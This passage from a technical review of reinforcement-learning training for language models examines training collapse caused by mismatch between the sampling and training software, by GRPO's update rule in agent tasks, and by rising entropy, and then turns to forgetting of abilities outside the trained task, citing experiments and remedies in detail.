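BBG's results include the starting model and extend to k = 256, but they come from a single Qwen model. UCPO's three models are also all from the Qwen family. Testing only one family is a limitation because Li and colleagues got different results from different families. On mathematics, their Qwen model gained average coverage even with plain GRPO, but their Llama model lost 3.3 points with GRPO and still ended 0.6 points below its starting model with forward KL.

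## Collapse caused by differences between sampling and training software

A model that has lost some coverage still works, but a training collapse can ruin it. The cause may be the software that runs the algorithm rather than the algorithm itself.

Most training systems use two programs. An inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates the rollouts, and a training engine such as FSDP or Megatron computes the gradients. The inference engine has specialized GPU routines (kernels) to speed up generation, which has to happen one token at a time. The training engine already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens in parallel. In each step, the inference engine records the probability of every token it generates. The training engine then recomputes these probabilities, updates the weights and sends the new weights to the inference engine (*End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning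 on Blackwell*, 2026). The two engines compute different probabilities even though they use the same weights, which researchers call the training-inference mismatch.

### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Computers round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2, because the format has no 2.5 and rounds it down. Language models normally use 16-bit formats with much smaller errors, but those errors pass through every layer. The order of the sums depends on the kernel and on the batch size (how many answers the GPU processes at once), which affects how the GPU divides the work.

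The number format determines how large the errors are. The usual format, BF16, covers a wide range of values at low precision. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/128 apart, compared with 1/1,024 in FP16, which has a narrower range. Some systems also run the sampler in 8 or 4 bits to save time and memory, which increases the mismatch.

Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive because each layer sends a token to only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, and a tiny numerical difference can change which ones it uses. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that rounding explained most of the small differences in such a model, while mismatches in which experts were used greatly increased the number of extreme differences.

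The sampling and training programs agree closely on most tokens. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) compared the two programs' probabilities for one sentence written by Qwen3-8B. The probabilities were nearly identical at most positions, but at one position the sampler's most likely token was "that", while the trainer gave a probability of 0.56 to a colon and a line break.

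### How this makes training off-policy

If π is the model as the trainer computes it, the policy gradient is the average of

R(y) × ∇ log π(y)

over answers y sampled from π, where R is the reward. The answers actually come from the sampler's distribution, μ. Training is therefore slightly off-policy even if every rollout comes from the latest weights. Multiplying each term by the importance weight π(y)/μ(y) would correct the average exactly.

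*LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a text, image and audio model from the Chinese company Meituan, describes an extreme case. Some tokens had a probability above 0.4 in the sampler and as little as 0.01 in the trainer. At those values, the sampler produces the token about 40 times as often as the trainer's version of the model would, and an importance weight of 0.01/0.4 = 0.025 would compensate. GRPO's clipping usually can't detect the problem because it compares the trainer's current probability with the trainer's earlier one, a ratio that starts at 1 however far off the sampler was.

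Small differences can also do harm if they always point the same way. Suppose the trainer gives two tokens a probability of 0.50 each, the sampler gives them 0.52 and 0.48, and every answer earns a reward of 1. Neither token is better, and if the probabilities matched, the updates would cancel out on average. The mismatch instead gives the first token's logit an average push of 0.52 − 0.50 = 0.02. The trainer's probabilities move towards the sampler's, but the sampler then receives the new weights and adds its bias again, so the gap never closes. Marek and Ryabinin call this drift. GRPO's group-relative advantages reduce drift but don't remove it, because the expected advantage is still positive partway through an answer that is likely to succeed.

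To test the idea, Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-1.7B on arithmetic puzzles and slightly altered the sampler's weights. Training was least stable with rewards of 1 and 0 and most stable with group-relative rewards, as one would expect from drift. When they trained on a fixed set of answers instead, only the 1-and-0 rewards were stable. Fixed text creates no feedback loop, which helps explain why SFT can use text from a completely different model.

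### Training without the mismatch

In May 2026, Zhong and colleagues directly tested whether the mismatch causes collapse by removing it with a sampler called VeXact. VeXact uses the same model code and kernels as the trainer, and its kernels always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, so the sampler's token probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit. The comparison runs used vLLM as the sampler, with the same models, data and algorithm.

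The first experiments used REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with a single update per batch, which rules out stale rollouts and clipping as causes. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved until about step 280 and then got worse. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534. A dense 1.7-billion-parameter model was also much more stable with VeXact.

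Zhong and colleagues then trained the smaller model with GRPO. The reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, they tried both common ways of computing the clipping ratio:

- When the ratio used the trainer's recomputed probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665.
- When it used the probabilities recorded by the sampler, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there.

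The second result can occur even though the sampler's probabilities are the right ones to compare with, because the gradient still comes from the trainer's version of the model, and an improvement there may not carry over to the sampler. In the first ten steps of a run on GSM8K, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the one indicated by their advantage. With VeXact, none did. *Sampler Replay* (2026) therefore argues that training should aim to improve the sampler, not the trainer.

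Common diagnostics can also miss damage from the mismatch. In the run with recomputed probabilities, KL estimates based on the clipping ratio stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. Those estimates compare the trainer's probabilities only with each other, whereas comparing them directly with the sampler's measures the mismatch.

The GRPO result held up with two more random seeds, and VeXact was also more stable on a second dataset and with a Llama model. The REINFORCE runs used one seed, and all the tasks were mathematics. Still, removing the mismatch prevented collapse, which is strong evidence that the mismatch alone can cause it. An ordinary sampler won't necessarily ruin a run, however. Marek and Ryabinin trained a similar 30-billion-parameter model for 800 steps with a mildly quantized sampler and no correction, and it remained stable.

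### A few extreme tokens

*LongCat-Next* reports a collapse during training on image understanding. Entropy rose sharply, instead of falling as it usually does under GRPO, and the rollouts filled with garbled text. The gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) and the mismatch rose along with entropy, and the reward eventually declined.

The team traced the problem to a few tokens, sometimes only one in an answer. These tokens had probabilities of 0.4 in the sampler and 0.01 in the trainer, while the other tokens in the same answers differed by only about 0.001. A bad token also affects what follows, because the model has to continue from text it would almost never have written. When training reinforces such text, the model produces more of it.

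Importance weights delayed the rise in entropy by only a few steps, probably because a weight of 0.025 nearly eliminates the update on the bad token, but the tokens after it have weights near 1 and still count in full. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, saw a similar effect with rollouts up to 1,024 updates old, a separate source of off-policy data. Ignoring only the tokens with extreme ratios did not prevent collapse, but ignoring the tokens after them did. Taking the geometric mean of the ratios over a whole answer doesn't help either, since one ratio of 0.025 among 999 ratios of 1 gives a mean of 0.996.

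*LongCat-Next* therefore discards an entire answer if the two probabilities of any token differ by more than a set threshold. It also discards answers with unusually high entropy for their batch. With both filters, rewards rose steadily. The diagnosis is plausible but less well supported than the VeXact result. The mismatch, entropy and gradient norm all rose together, so it is unclear which caused which, and the entropy filter alone could have prevented much of the explosion.

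### How much mismatch different methods tolerate

In *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (November 2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues made the sampler progressively less accurate to measure how much mismatch training could tolerate. They measured mismatch as the average KL divergence per token, which was 0.0008 nats for ordinary vLLM. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 200 steps with REINFORCE, GRPO and on-policy distillation, in which the model learns from its own answers but a fixed teacher model scores every token.

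| Sampler | Mismatch relative to ordinary vLLM | REINFORCE | GRPO | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, except first and last layers | about 12 times | Broke, accuracy down 63 points | Held | Held |
| 4-bit, with the first layer's cache in 16 bits | about 60 times | Broke, accuracy down 59 points | Broke, accuracy down 15 points | Held |
| Random noise added to the weights | about 120 times | Broke, accuracy down 21 points | Broke, more answers hit the length limit | Held |
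| 8-bit in every layer | at least 700 times | Broke | Broke | Broke |

In another run, distillation remained stable at up to 230 times the ordinary mismatch and failed at about 490 times. The advantage term in distillation falls to zero once the model matches the teacher, whichever sampler generated the text. Reinforcement learning keeps rewarding correct answers, so a biased sampler keeps shifting the model.

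These thresholds are rough because most combinations had only one run and there are no REINFORCE results between 1 and 12 times. REINFORCE also lost the most accuracy under the smallest of these mismatches, so average KL is a poor guide to the amount of damage. REINFORCE used plain rewards of 1 and 0, the least stable choice in Marek and Ryabinin's experiment, which may explain some of its disadvantage against GRPO. The 200-step runs were also short. With ordinary vLLM, the larger model in Zhong and colleagues' test began to decline only after step 280.

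The same study provides good evidence for drift. Marek and Ryabinin's remedy, score centering, subtracts the average push that the mismatch would produce even if every answer had the same reward. It raised REINFORCE's accuracy by 61 points with the 8-bit sampler and GRPO's by 16.5 points with the 4-bit one. Control runs that calculated the correction without applying it still collapsed.

### Precision, importance weights or a lower learning rate

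Researchers disagree about what needs fixing. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, treat the mismatch as a problem of numerical precision and replace BF16 with FP16. Marek and Ryabinin say this greatly reduces the mismatch but does not eliminate it.

In *When Speed Kills Stability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) prefer importance weights. According to *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues argue that weighting each token separately leaves a bias and that the weight should apply to the whole answer. But a whole-answer weight has high variance because it is the product of the answer's token ratios. If 1,000 ratios are each 1% too high, the weight is about 21,000 times what it should be.

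Even single-token weights can be unstable. Yu, Zhao and colleagues write a token's weight as

k = p + (1 − p) × exp(ε)

where p is the trainer's probability and ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the token. If exp(ε) is 10, the weight is 9.9 for a token with p = 0.01 but only 1.09 for one with p = 0.99. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, exp(ε) averaged 7.07, but its square averaged 9.2 million, because a few tokens had enormous values. Trainers therefore cap large weights or drop the tokens that have them, which brings back some of the bias. Yu, Zhao and colleagues use a cap that tightens as p rises. It gave the best average accuracy of the methods they compared on three mixture-of-experts models.

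*Beyond Precision*, published in February 2026, argues that the mismatch changes during training rather than being a fixed numerical fault. It shares three authors with *When Speed Kills Stability*. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with one update per batch, and both the mismatch and the gradient norm grew during the run. The mismatch rose sharply at around step 300, just as accuracy collapsed. Cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch low.

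Their explanation is that noise in the gradient reduces progress in proportion to the square of the learning rate, while useful progress is roughly proportional to the learning rate. Lowering the rate tenfold therefore makes each step about ten times less useful but reduces the harm from noise a hundredfold. To avoid slow training from the start, they keep the original rate at first and then halve it at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. They base the interval on when answer length suddenly jumps, which was at about step 110 in the 4-billion-parameter model and step 90 in an 8-billion-parameter one. The mismatch accumulates over longer answers, and their upper bound on the resulting gradient error grows with the square of the length. The best interval was about 1.8 times the number of steps before the jump. For the smaller model, 204 steps worked, while 250 only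 postponed the collapse. This rule was fitted to two related models and may not carry over to others.

The remedies have had mixed results:

| Remedy | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 instead of BF16 | Zhang and colleagues | Collapsed much as before |
| Capped token weights | Zhang and colleagues | No collapse |
| Capped token weights | *LongCat-Next* | Rise in entropy delayed by a few steps |
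| Dropping tokens with large weights | Zhang and colleagues | Collapsed |
| Capped token weights, and rejecting answers with a large total mismatch | Zhong and colleagues | Close to the run without mismatch |
| Discarding answers with an extreme token or high entropy | *LongCat-Next* | Reward rose steadily |
| Score centering | Yu, Wang and colleagues | Prevented both failures it was tested on |
| Halving the learning rate at intervals | Zhang and colleagues | No collapse, including with FP16 |

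The failed FP16 run shows that greater precision does not always prevent collapse. But it is weak evidence against a numerical cause, because FP16 leaves some mismatch between the sampling and training software. VeXact removes all of this mismatch, and the runs that used it stayed stable without a special learning-rate schedule. In those training setups, the software difference was therefore necessary for collapse.

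The learning-rate result is compatible with this. Drift builds up through updates, so smaller updates slow it down even if the software stays the same. The mismatch can also grow without any change in the software. Yu, Zhao and colleagues found that the typical size of ε barely depends on how confident the model is, but its effect on probabilities does. For a small ε, the sampler's and trainer's probabilities differ by about p(1 − p)ε. With ε = 0.1, that is 0.025 at p = 0.5 and 0.001 at p = 0.99. On this account, the numerical difference starts the problem, and training that makes the model less certain amplifies it by widening the gap between sampler and trainer, which distorts later updates further.

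That would also explain why the mismatch and the collapse appear at the same time in Zhang and colleagues' run, although we can't tell from the timing alone which came first. A direct test would repeat that run with VeXact at the original learning rate. If the run still collapsed, something other than the mismatch would have to be the cause. Even if it succeeded, many training setups would still need the other remedies, because exact matching slows down sampling and isn't possible when the sampler is deliberately run with fewer bits or older weights than the trainer.

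## Collapse caused by the update rule and by long agent tasks

Making the sampling and training software match exactly prevented collapse in mathematics runs. Training also often collapses for agents that use tools, and some researchers blame GRPO itself for those failures. A search agent writes a query, reads the passages that a search engine returns, and then searches again or answers. Each round is called a turn. The checker scores only the final answer, and GRPO applies that score to everything the model wrote in every turn.

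### How punishing wrong answers can hurt right ones

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained search agents on factual questions and found that individual correct responses became less likely during training, even while the reward was rising. This is possible because a question can have many correct responses, so each one can become less likely while their combined probability grows.

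They call the problem lazy likelihood displacement. It occurs when an update changes the log-probability of a correct response y to question x by

Δ = log π_new(y | x) − log π_old(y | x) ≤ ε

where ε is negative, zero or very small. An update that rewards a response should make Δ clearly positive.

The proposed explanation is that right and wrong attempts share text. In one example, two attempts at naming the winner of a 2015 rugby final sent almost the same query and found the same article. One answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and the other "North Queensland", which the checker marked wrong. The update then made the second attempt's query less likely along with its answer, although the query was fine.

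Whether shared text loses probability depends on which rollouts share it. Suppose two of five rollouts are right, so each right one has an advantage of 1.22 and each wrong one has −0.82. If all five open with the same query, the advantages cancel. If only one right rollout and all three wrong ones use it, their advantages sum to 1.22 − 3 × 0.82, or about −1.2, and the query becomes less likely.

The texts don't have to be identical. In the theory of Deng and colleagues, a token y′ in a wrong response pushes down a token y in a right one in proportion to

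⟨h, h′⟩ × ⟨e_y − π, e_y′ − π′⟩

Here h and h′ are the model's internal representations just before the two tokens, π and π′ are its predicted probabilities, and e_y is a list with 1 for the token y and 0 for all others. The first factor is large when the two contexts have similar representations. The second factor grows as the model becomes less confident. When the token and context are the same in both cases and there is only one other possible token, the second factor is 2(1 − p)², where p is the token's predicted probability. This equals 0.02 at p = 0.9 and 0.5 at p = 0.5, a 25-fold increase.

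A fall in confidence can therefore strengthen the next push from wrong responses, which lowers confidence again. Deng and colleagues call this a death spiral. But low confidence also strengthens the push from right responses, so the spiral occurs only when the push from wrong responses is stronger.

### From stagnation to crash in search agents

Search results make low confidence more common, because the model has to continue from text it would not have written. Training skips the search-result tokens, but they stay in the context. Both sizes of Qwen2.5 tested assigned lower probability to responses with more search rounds.

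The decline went through three stages. At first, the likelihood of correct responses hardly changed while the reward rose. Between about steps 60 and 120, the likelihood fell slowly, but the reward kept rising and the gradient norm stayed steady, so someone watching only the reward would have missed the decline. After step 120, the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradient norm exploded and the reward fell.

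During the same period, a growing share of wrong attempts began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct attempt, reaching about 60% by step 140. The text of the first turn was initially more likely than the text of the second, but became less likely at around step 110. This fits the explanation, since right and wrong attempts have most in common at the start.

A more direct test used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and up to 50 training questions. For each question, the team applied a single GRPO update, measured the change in the likelihood of correct responses, and then restored the weights. Between steps 120 and 140, the update lowered that likelihood for more than half of the questions. Each update used only that question's own rollouts, so interference from other questions can't explain the drop.

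Entropy rose slowly and then sharply before the collapse, while response length and the share of valid searches barely changed. In one late attempt to name the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*, the model wrote a long run of unrelated words before its first valid search.

### A penalty for making good responses less likely

The proposed remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty to the GRPO loss. For every attempt with an advantage of zero or more, it checks whether the model's text in each turn has become less likely overall. If so, it penalizes the tokens whose log-probability fell. For example, if the log-probabilities of a turn's two tokens change by +0.3 and −0.1, LLDS applies no penalty. If they change by +0.1 and −0.3, it penalizes the second token.

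With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ordinary GRPO collapsed at around step 200. A penalty weight of 0.01 delayed this to about step 220, and a weight of 0.2 kept the run stable for at least 500 steps. The table shows average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks, in percent:

| Starting model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, weaker penalty on answer tokens | 31.2 | 44.0 |
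| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 33.6 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.6 | 48.3 |

Ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 steps on all four models, so its scores come from the best checkpoint before the collapse. The largest relative gain is 41% (the abstract gives 45.2%), and stability alone doesn't explain it. With the full penalty, the 3B model stayed stable but searched only once per question. Relaxing the penalty on the final answer led it to search more than twice.

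Stopping the fall in likelihood prevented the crash, which is good evidence that the fall is a necessary step towards it. This is weaker evidence about what starts the fall, because the penalty would also counteract a fall caused by something else, such as software mismatch. Deng and colleagues object that mismatch doesn't explain why PPO stays stable on similar tasks. But two algorithms can differ in how well they tolerate the same mismatch, as GRPO and REINFORCE did in the experiments with degraded samplers.

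### Crashes in shopping and puzzle tasks

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, looked for the cause by changing GRPO one part at a time. (They are a different team from the one behind *The Choice of Divergence*.) Their agents bought products in a simulated web shop, WebShop, or pushed boxes to targets in the puzzle game Sokoban. The table gives average rewards:

| Task | Model | GRPO | PPO, by token | PPO, by turn |
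|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, no reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, long reasoning | Crash | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | Crash | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | Crash | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Li and colleagues investigated the crash of the Qwen3 model with long reasoning. They first suspected entropy collapse, in which nearly identical rollouts would make GRPO's normalized rewards fluctuate. They stopped dividing by the standard deviation, but the run still crashed, and the spread of rewards during training did not suggest entropy collapse. They conclude only that entropy collapse "may not be the primary issue", and they are right to be cautious because the spread of rewards is an indirect sign of entropy.

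Removing the KL penalty made little difference, so the penalty did not cause the crash. Training on more questions with fewer rollouts each delayed the crash slightly.

They blame two features of GRPO instead. GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage, although some turns are easier and matter less than others. It also estimates that advantage from a small group of attempts, so the estimate is noisy when the environment responds differently each time. They argue that the model then overtrains on the easy turns and collapses.

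PPO avoids the group comparison by training a second model, the critic, to predict the final reward from the attempt so far. Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 before the first turn, 0.8 before the second and 0.2 before the third, and the attempt then fails with a reward of 0. In its simplest form, the turn-level method scores each turn by how much the prediction changes after it, using the actual reward after the last turn, so the three turns get +0.3, −0.6 and −0.2. The first turn gets credit for raising the prediction, while GRPO would give all three the same penalty.

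But a less noisy baseline, rather than this credit, probably prevented the crashes. The token-level version avoided all three crashes, but it only worked with settings that make the advantage equal to the final reward minus the current prediction. In the example, those advantages are −0.5, −0.8 and −0.2, so the good first turn is still punished. Even the turn-level method, at its preferred settings, gives the first turn about −0.40 because it also counts what happened later. No experiment tested the two proposed causes separately.

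### Entropy that rises before a crash

*Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, November 2026) studies what happens just before a collapse rather than what starts it. It defines a run as collapsing at step t if, within the next 50 gradient steps, the reward falls below half its value at t and then stays there for at least ten consecutive steps.

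Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were trained on mathematics, and Qwen3-4B was also trained on questions that require several searches. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the reward collapsed somewhere between about step 160 and step 600, and entropy rose sharply as it did.

To find the responsible updates, they estimated how much each sampled token s changes entropy:

ΔH ≈ −η × ρ × A × ( c_s − Σ p_j c_j ), with c_j = p_j (log p_j + H)

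Here p_j is the probability of token j, H the entropy, η the learning rate, A the advantage, and ρ the ratio that clipping limits. This is the covariance mechanism applied to a single sampled token. For a model choosing among three tokens, with η and ρ set to 1, it gives:

| Probability of the sampled token | Change in entropy if A = +1 | Change in entropy if A = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.14 | +0.14 |
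| 0.2 | +0.33 | −0.33 |
| 0.1 | +0.32 | −0.32 |

Entropy rises when training rewards an unlikely token or punishes a likely one. The estimate of this change does not account for weights being shared across contexts, but its running total followed the measured entropy before each collapse, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.95. Two rising quantities often correlate, so experiments that remove updates give stronger evidence.

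YSS and colleagues first dropped every token predicted to raise entropy by more than a threshold (0.1 or 0.2, leaving out the learning rate). All four runs stayed stable for as long as they were followed. In a second version, they also dropped tokens predicted to lower entropy by more than 0.1, and all four runs collapsed earlier than with no filter. Gemma3-4B, trained on competition mathematics, collapsed at about step 500 without a filter and about step 250 with the two-sided one. The one-sided filter therefore can't have worked merely by removing updates, because the two-sided filter removed even more.

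On the search task, Qwen3-4B was stable with a threshold of 0.1 but collapsed at about step 700 with a threshold of 0.2. The pattern was the same with two more random seeds.

However, the team deliberately chose settings that lead to collapse. Clipping let the probability of a rewarded token grow tenfold, instead of by the usual 20%. Since ρ multiplies the estimate, a rewarded rare token that has already tripled in probability gets three times the push. The experiments show how such runs break down and how to stabilize them, but they don't measure how often ordinary runs fail this way.

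### Too little entropy and too much

Reports of falling and rising entropy mostly describe different failures. When entropy falls to near zero, learning stalls, but the model may keep its accuracy, as in the runs of Cui and colleagues. When entropy explodes, the model increasingly samples tokens that don't fit the context, and its answers stop making sense. YSS and colleagues make a similar distinction, treating low entropy as an exploration problem and entropy growth as a stability problem.

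Verma's coding agent broke down at very low entropy, so a crash does not always come with a sharp rise in entropy.

Whether entropy rises or falls depends on the balance of updates. Under standard clipping, rewards for likely tokens usually dominate, so entropy falls. Loosening the upper clipping bound or punishing many previously likely tokens pushes entropy up. For example, when a search agent's failed attempts share an opening, training punishes the previously likely tokens in that opening, which may be why lazy likelihood displacement came with rising entropy.

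A remedy for one failure can therefore cause the other. *DAPO* prevented entropy collapse with an upper clipping bound of 1.28, while the runs that YSS and colleagues pushed to collapse had an upper bound of 10. Their one-sided filter would presumably make entropy fall faster in a run where it was already falling.

### Does a narrowing range of strategies end in a crash?

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, from October 2026, argues that gradual narrowing itself leads to sudden collapse. It counts two answers as the same strategy if updates that reinforce one also reinforce the other, and if both respond similarly to updates on other answers. In a check on MATH-500, answers grouped this way largely matched recognizable solution methods.

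The argument combines two theorems. According to the first, as long as accuracy stays above zero and below 100%, GRPO and two of its relatives will very probably concentrate almost all the probability for a question on one strategy. This assumes a small learning rate η and long answers of L tokens, with 1/η much larger than L but much smaller than L³. The second theorem sets a minimum number of usable strategies:

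number of strategies ≥ C × m × N^(P − γ)

N is the number of test questions, P is the accuracy, m is the smallest number of strategies that any question had before training, and C is a constant. γ is the chance that an answer to one question matches the correct answer to another, and it has to be small. According to the argument, training keeps removing strategies until too few remain to support the accuracy, which then falls suddenly.

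The calculation does not support this claim. The proof counts strategies separately for each question, and C × m is always below 2. For 30 AIME questions and an accuracy of 43%, the minimum number of strategies is therefore less than 2 × 30^0.43, or about nine. A model with only one strategy left for each question would still have 30 in total, which satisfies the bound until accuracy reaches about 80%.

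The two proofs also give different rates for how fast the model changes. In the first, a strategy's share can change at a rate of order ηL² per step, while the second treats each step's relative change as of order η. With η = 10⁻⁶ and L = 1,000, these rates differ by a factor of a million. By the second proof, the model hardly changes during the period when, by the first, it concentrates on one strategy. The paper concludes from this conflict that accuracy must fall, but the conflict could equally mean that one of the approximations is wrong.

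The proposed warning signal, the Mirrored Entanglement Index, is easier to defend. It compares the gradients v_i of the sampled answers with respect to the model's logits:

MEI = ‖Σ v_i‖² / Σ ‖v_i‖²

The index is about 1 when the rollouts' gradients are unrelated and 16, the number of rollouts, when they are identical. The alarm threshold is 1.013, three standard deviations from the normal level in models before reinforcement learning. In a GRPO run, the index crossed this threshold early in training, well before its final surge and the fall in accuracy. But with 16 gradients of equal length, 1.013 corresponds to an average cosine similarity of only 0.0009. Crossing the threshold can be an early sign of change, but it is far from showing that the model has only one strategy left.

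In the experiments, accuracy dropped abruptly late in training with GRPO, *DAPO*'s algorithm, the GSPO variant, and GRPO with either of two divergence penalties. Under the paper's analysis, concentration should not cause collapse on the multiple-choice benchmark GPQA, because with only four possible answers, γ is close to 1 and the bound no longer requires many strategies.

The remedy, Mesh Learning, gives the model hints towards four different methods for each training problem and adds a penalty when some methods gain probability faster than others. Training runs with Mesh Learning stayed stable. On AIME 2026, Qwen3-4B scored 43.3% after GRPO, 43.3% with the hints alone, and 56.7% with both the hints and the penalty. The penalty raises the probability of correct answers from methods that are falling behind, so it may work partly for the same reason as LLDS, by keeping good answers from becoming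 less likely.

None of this shows that gradual narrowing and sudden collapse are one process. Chen and colleagues' overtrained model lost coverage while its success rate on the training problems kept rising. Zhong and colleagues prevented collapse by removing the software mismatch, without trying to preserve strategies. They trained with GRPO, which according to the first theorem should have kept concentrating probability with or without the mismatch. Narrowing may still make some runs more fragile, but it isn't enough to cause collapse.

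## Evidence that abilities outside the training task get worse

Unlike narrowing and collapse, forgetting affects tasks that the training doesn't reward. Researchers have to test for it separately because the reward doesn't measure performance on those tasks.

OpenAI ran into the problem in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback. As *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the training also lowered performance on some public language benchmarks, a cost that researchers call the alignment tax. OpenAI's remedy, PPO-ptx, mixed pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning:

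objective = PPO's objective + γ × (average log-probability of pretraining text)

*Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the added term was meant to repair these losses, and that setting γ to 0 gives plain PPO. InstructGPT had also gone through SFT, so comparing it only with GPT-3 can't show which stage caused them.

### Vision-language models trained to reason

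More recent evidence comes from Phan and colleagues at Meta, who first posted their paper on the RECAP training method in October 2025. In the comparison of public models described earlier, they found losses in perception and in handling distorted inputs, but their wider results show that such comparisons need care. Vision-R1-7B scored 0 on AI2D, a multiple-choice test about diagrams on which its starting model scored 67.6%. Random guessing would score above 0, so the scoring software probably couldn't read the model's answers. OpenVLThinker-7B scored below the starting model even on the four reasoning benchmarks, which is hard to explain as forgetting in a model trained to reason. The public models had also gone through different mixtures of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

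In the more informative controlled run, Phan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 500 steps with GRPO on about 70,000 questions involving mathematics, charts and natural images. The perception loss of about 7% mentioned earlier matches the result on LISA, which tests whether a model can find the part of an image that a sentence describes. The model fell below its starting performance after about 100 steps. The table shows results on five of the nine benchmarks, in percent. OCRBench v2 tests reading text in images, and VizWiz contains blind people's questions about their photographs.

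| Training | LISA | OCRBench v2 | MMBench | VizWiz | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 65.13 | 39.49 | 71.82 | 50.82 | 26.29 |
| Reasoning questions only | 57.58 | 38.55 | 77.84 | 62.45 | 40.74 |
| With general data, equal weights | 65.18 | 38.06 | 75.34 | 54.05 | 36.07 |
| With general data, equal weights and a KL penalty | 65.08 | 39.56 | 73.11 | 53.12 | 33.98 |
| RECAP | 67.24 | 39.72 | 78.52 | 61.97 | 40.83 |

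Training on reasoning alone lowered the score on LISA by 7.6 points and on OCRBench v2 by 0.9, but raised it on the other seven benchmarks. Only the loss on LISA is clear, so the results don't show a general decline in vision. The run included no SFT, so reinforcement learning caused the changes, but part of the drop on LISA may come from longer answers. The trained model wrote long explanations even for simple visual questions. When Phan and colleagues rewarded explicit reasoning on a similar task, the model cut its reasoning from several hundred characters to almost none, which suggests that the reasoning wasn't useful there. Testing the original and trained models with direct answers would show how much of the loss on LISA is a loss of perception.

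### Why a KL penalty may not help, and what replay does

The reasoning-only run had no KL penalty, but adding one might not have prevented the loss, because the penalty is computed only on prompts from the training task. Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely tokens, and an update shifts their log-odds by 0.1 on mathematics prompts and by 1 on image prompts. The penalty would include only the KL divergence on the mathematics prompts, which is 0.0012 nats, even though the divergence on the image prompts is 0.11 nats, nearly 90 times as much.

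RECAP's experiments do not test this argument directly, because the only run with a KL penalty also trained on general data. On LISA, that run scored almost the same as the run with general data and no penalty.

Adding the general data, known as replay, was enough to prevent the loss on LISA. The replayed data consisted of text-reading tasks and RefCOCO, in which the model draws a box around the object that a phrase describes. RefCOCO is close to what LISA tests, so the result shows that continued practice preserves a skill, but not that replay protects abilities the training data doesn't cover.

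RECAP also adjusts the weight of each training objective, such as correct answers, correct format or accurate boxes. For each objective, let μ be the average loss over the last ten steps, μ′ the average over the ten steps before that, and σ the spread over all 20. The method computes

c = μ′/μ and i = σ/(μ + μ′)

and gives objective k the weight

λ_k = K × exp((c_k + i_k)/T) / Σ exp((c_j + i_j)/T)

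where K is the number of objectives, the sum runs over all of them, and T is 5. The value of c exceeds 1 when the loss is falling, and i is large when the loss is noisy. Once the model has learned the format, that objective has a c of about 1 and an i of about 0, so it gets less weight than one that is still improving or fluctuating.

The weights usually differ very little. Late in training, answer accuracy had an i of about 0.3. If accuracy and format were the only objectives, their weights would be 1.03 and 0.97. Yet RECAP beat equal weighting on all nine benchmarks, by almost eight points on VizWiz. This gain is surprisingly large for such a small adjustment, and ruling out chance would require repeated runs. The formula also does not distinguish well between an objective the model has mastered and one on which it is stuck, because c is about 1 in both cases.

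### Counting lost answers one by one

An unchanged average can hide forgetting. A model that loses 100 facts and gains 100 others has the same accuracy as before, but someone who needed one of the lost facts is worse off. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count two kinds of change:

- forgetting F, the share of questions answered correctly before training and incorrectly after it
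- backward transfer B, the share answered incorrectly before and correctly after

The change in average accuracy is B − F, so it can be zero when both are large.

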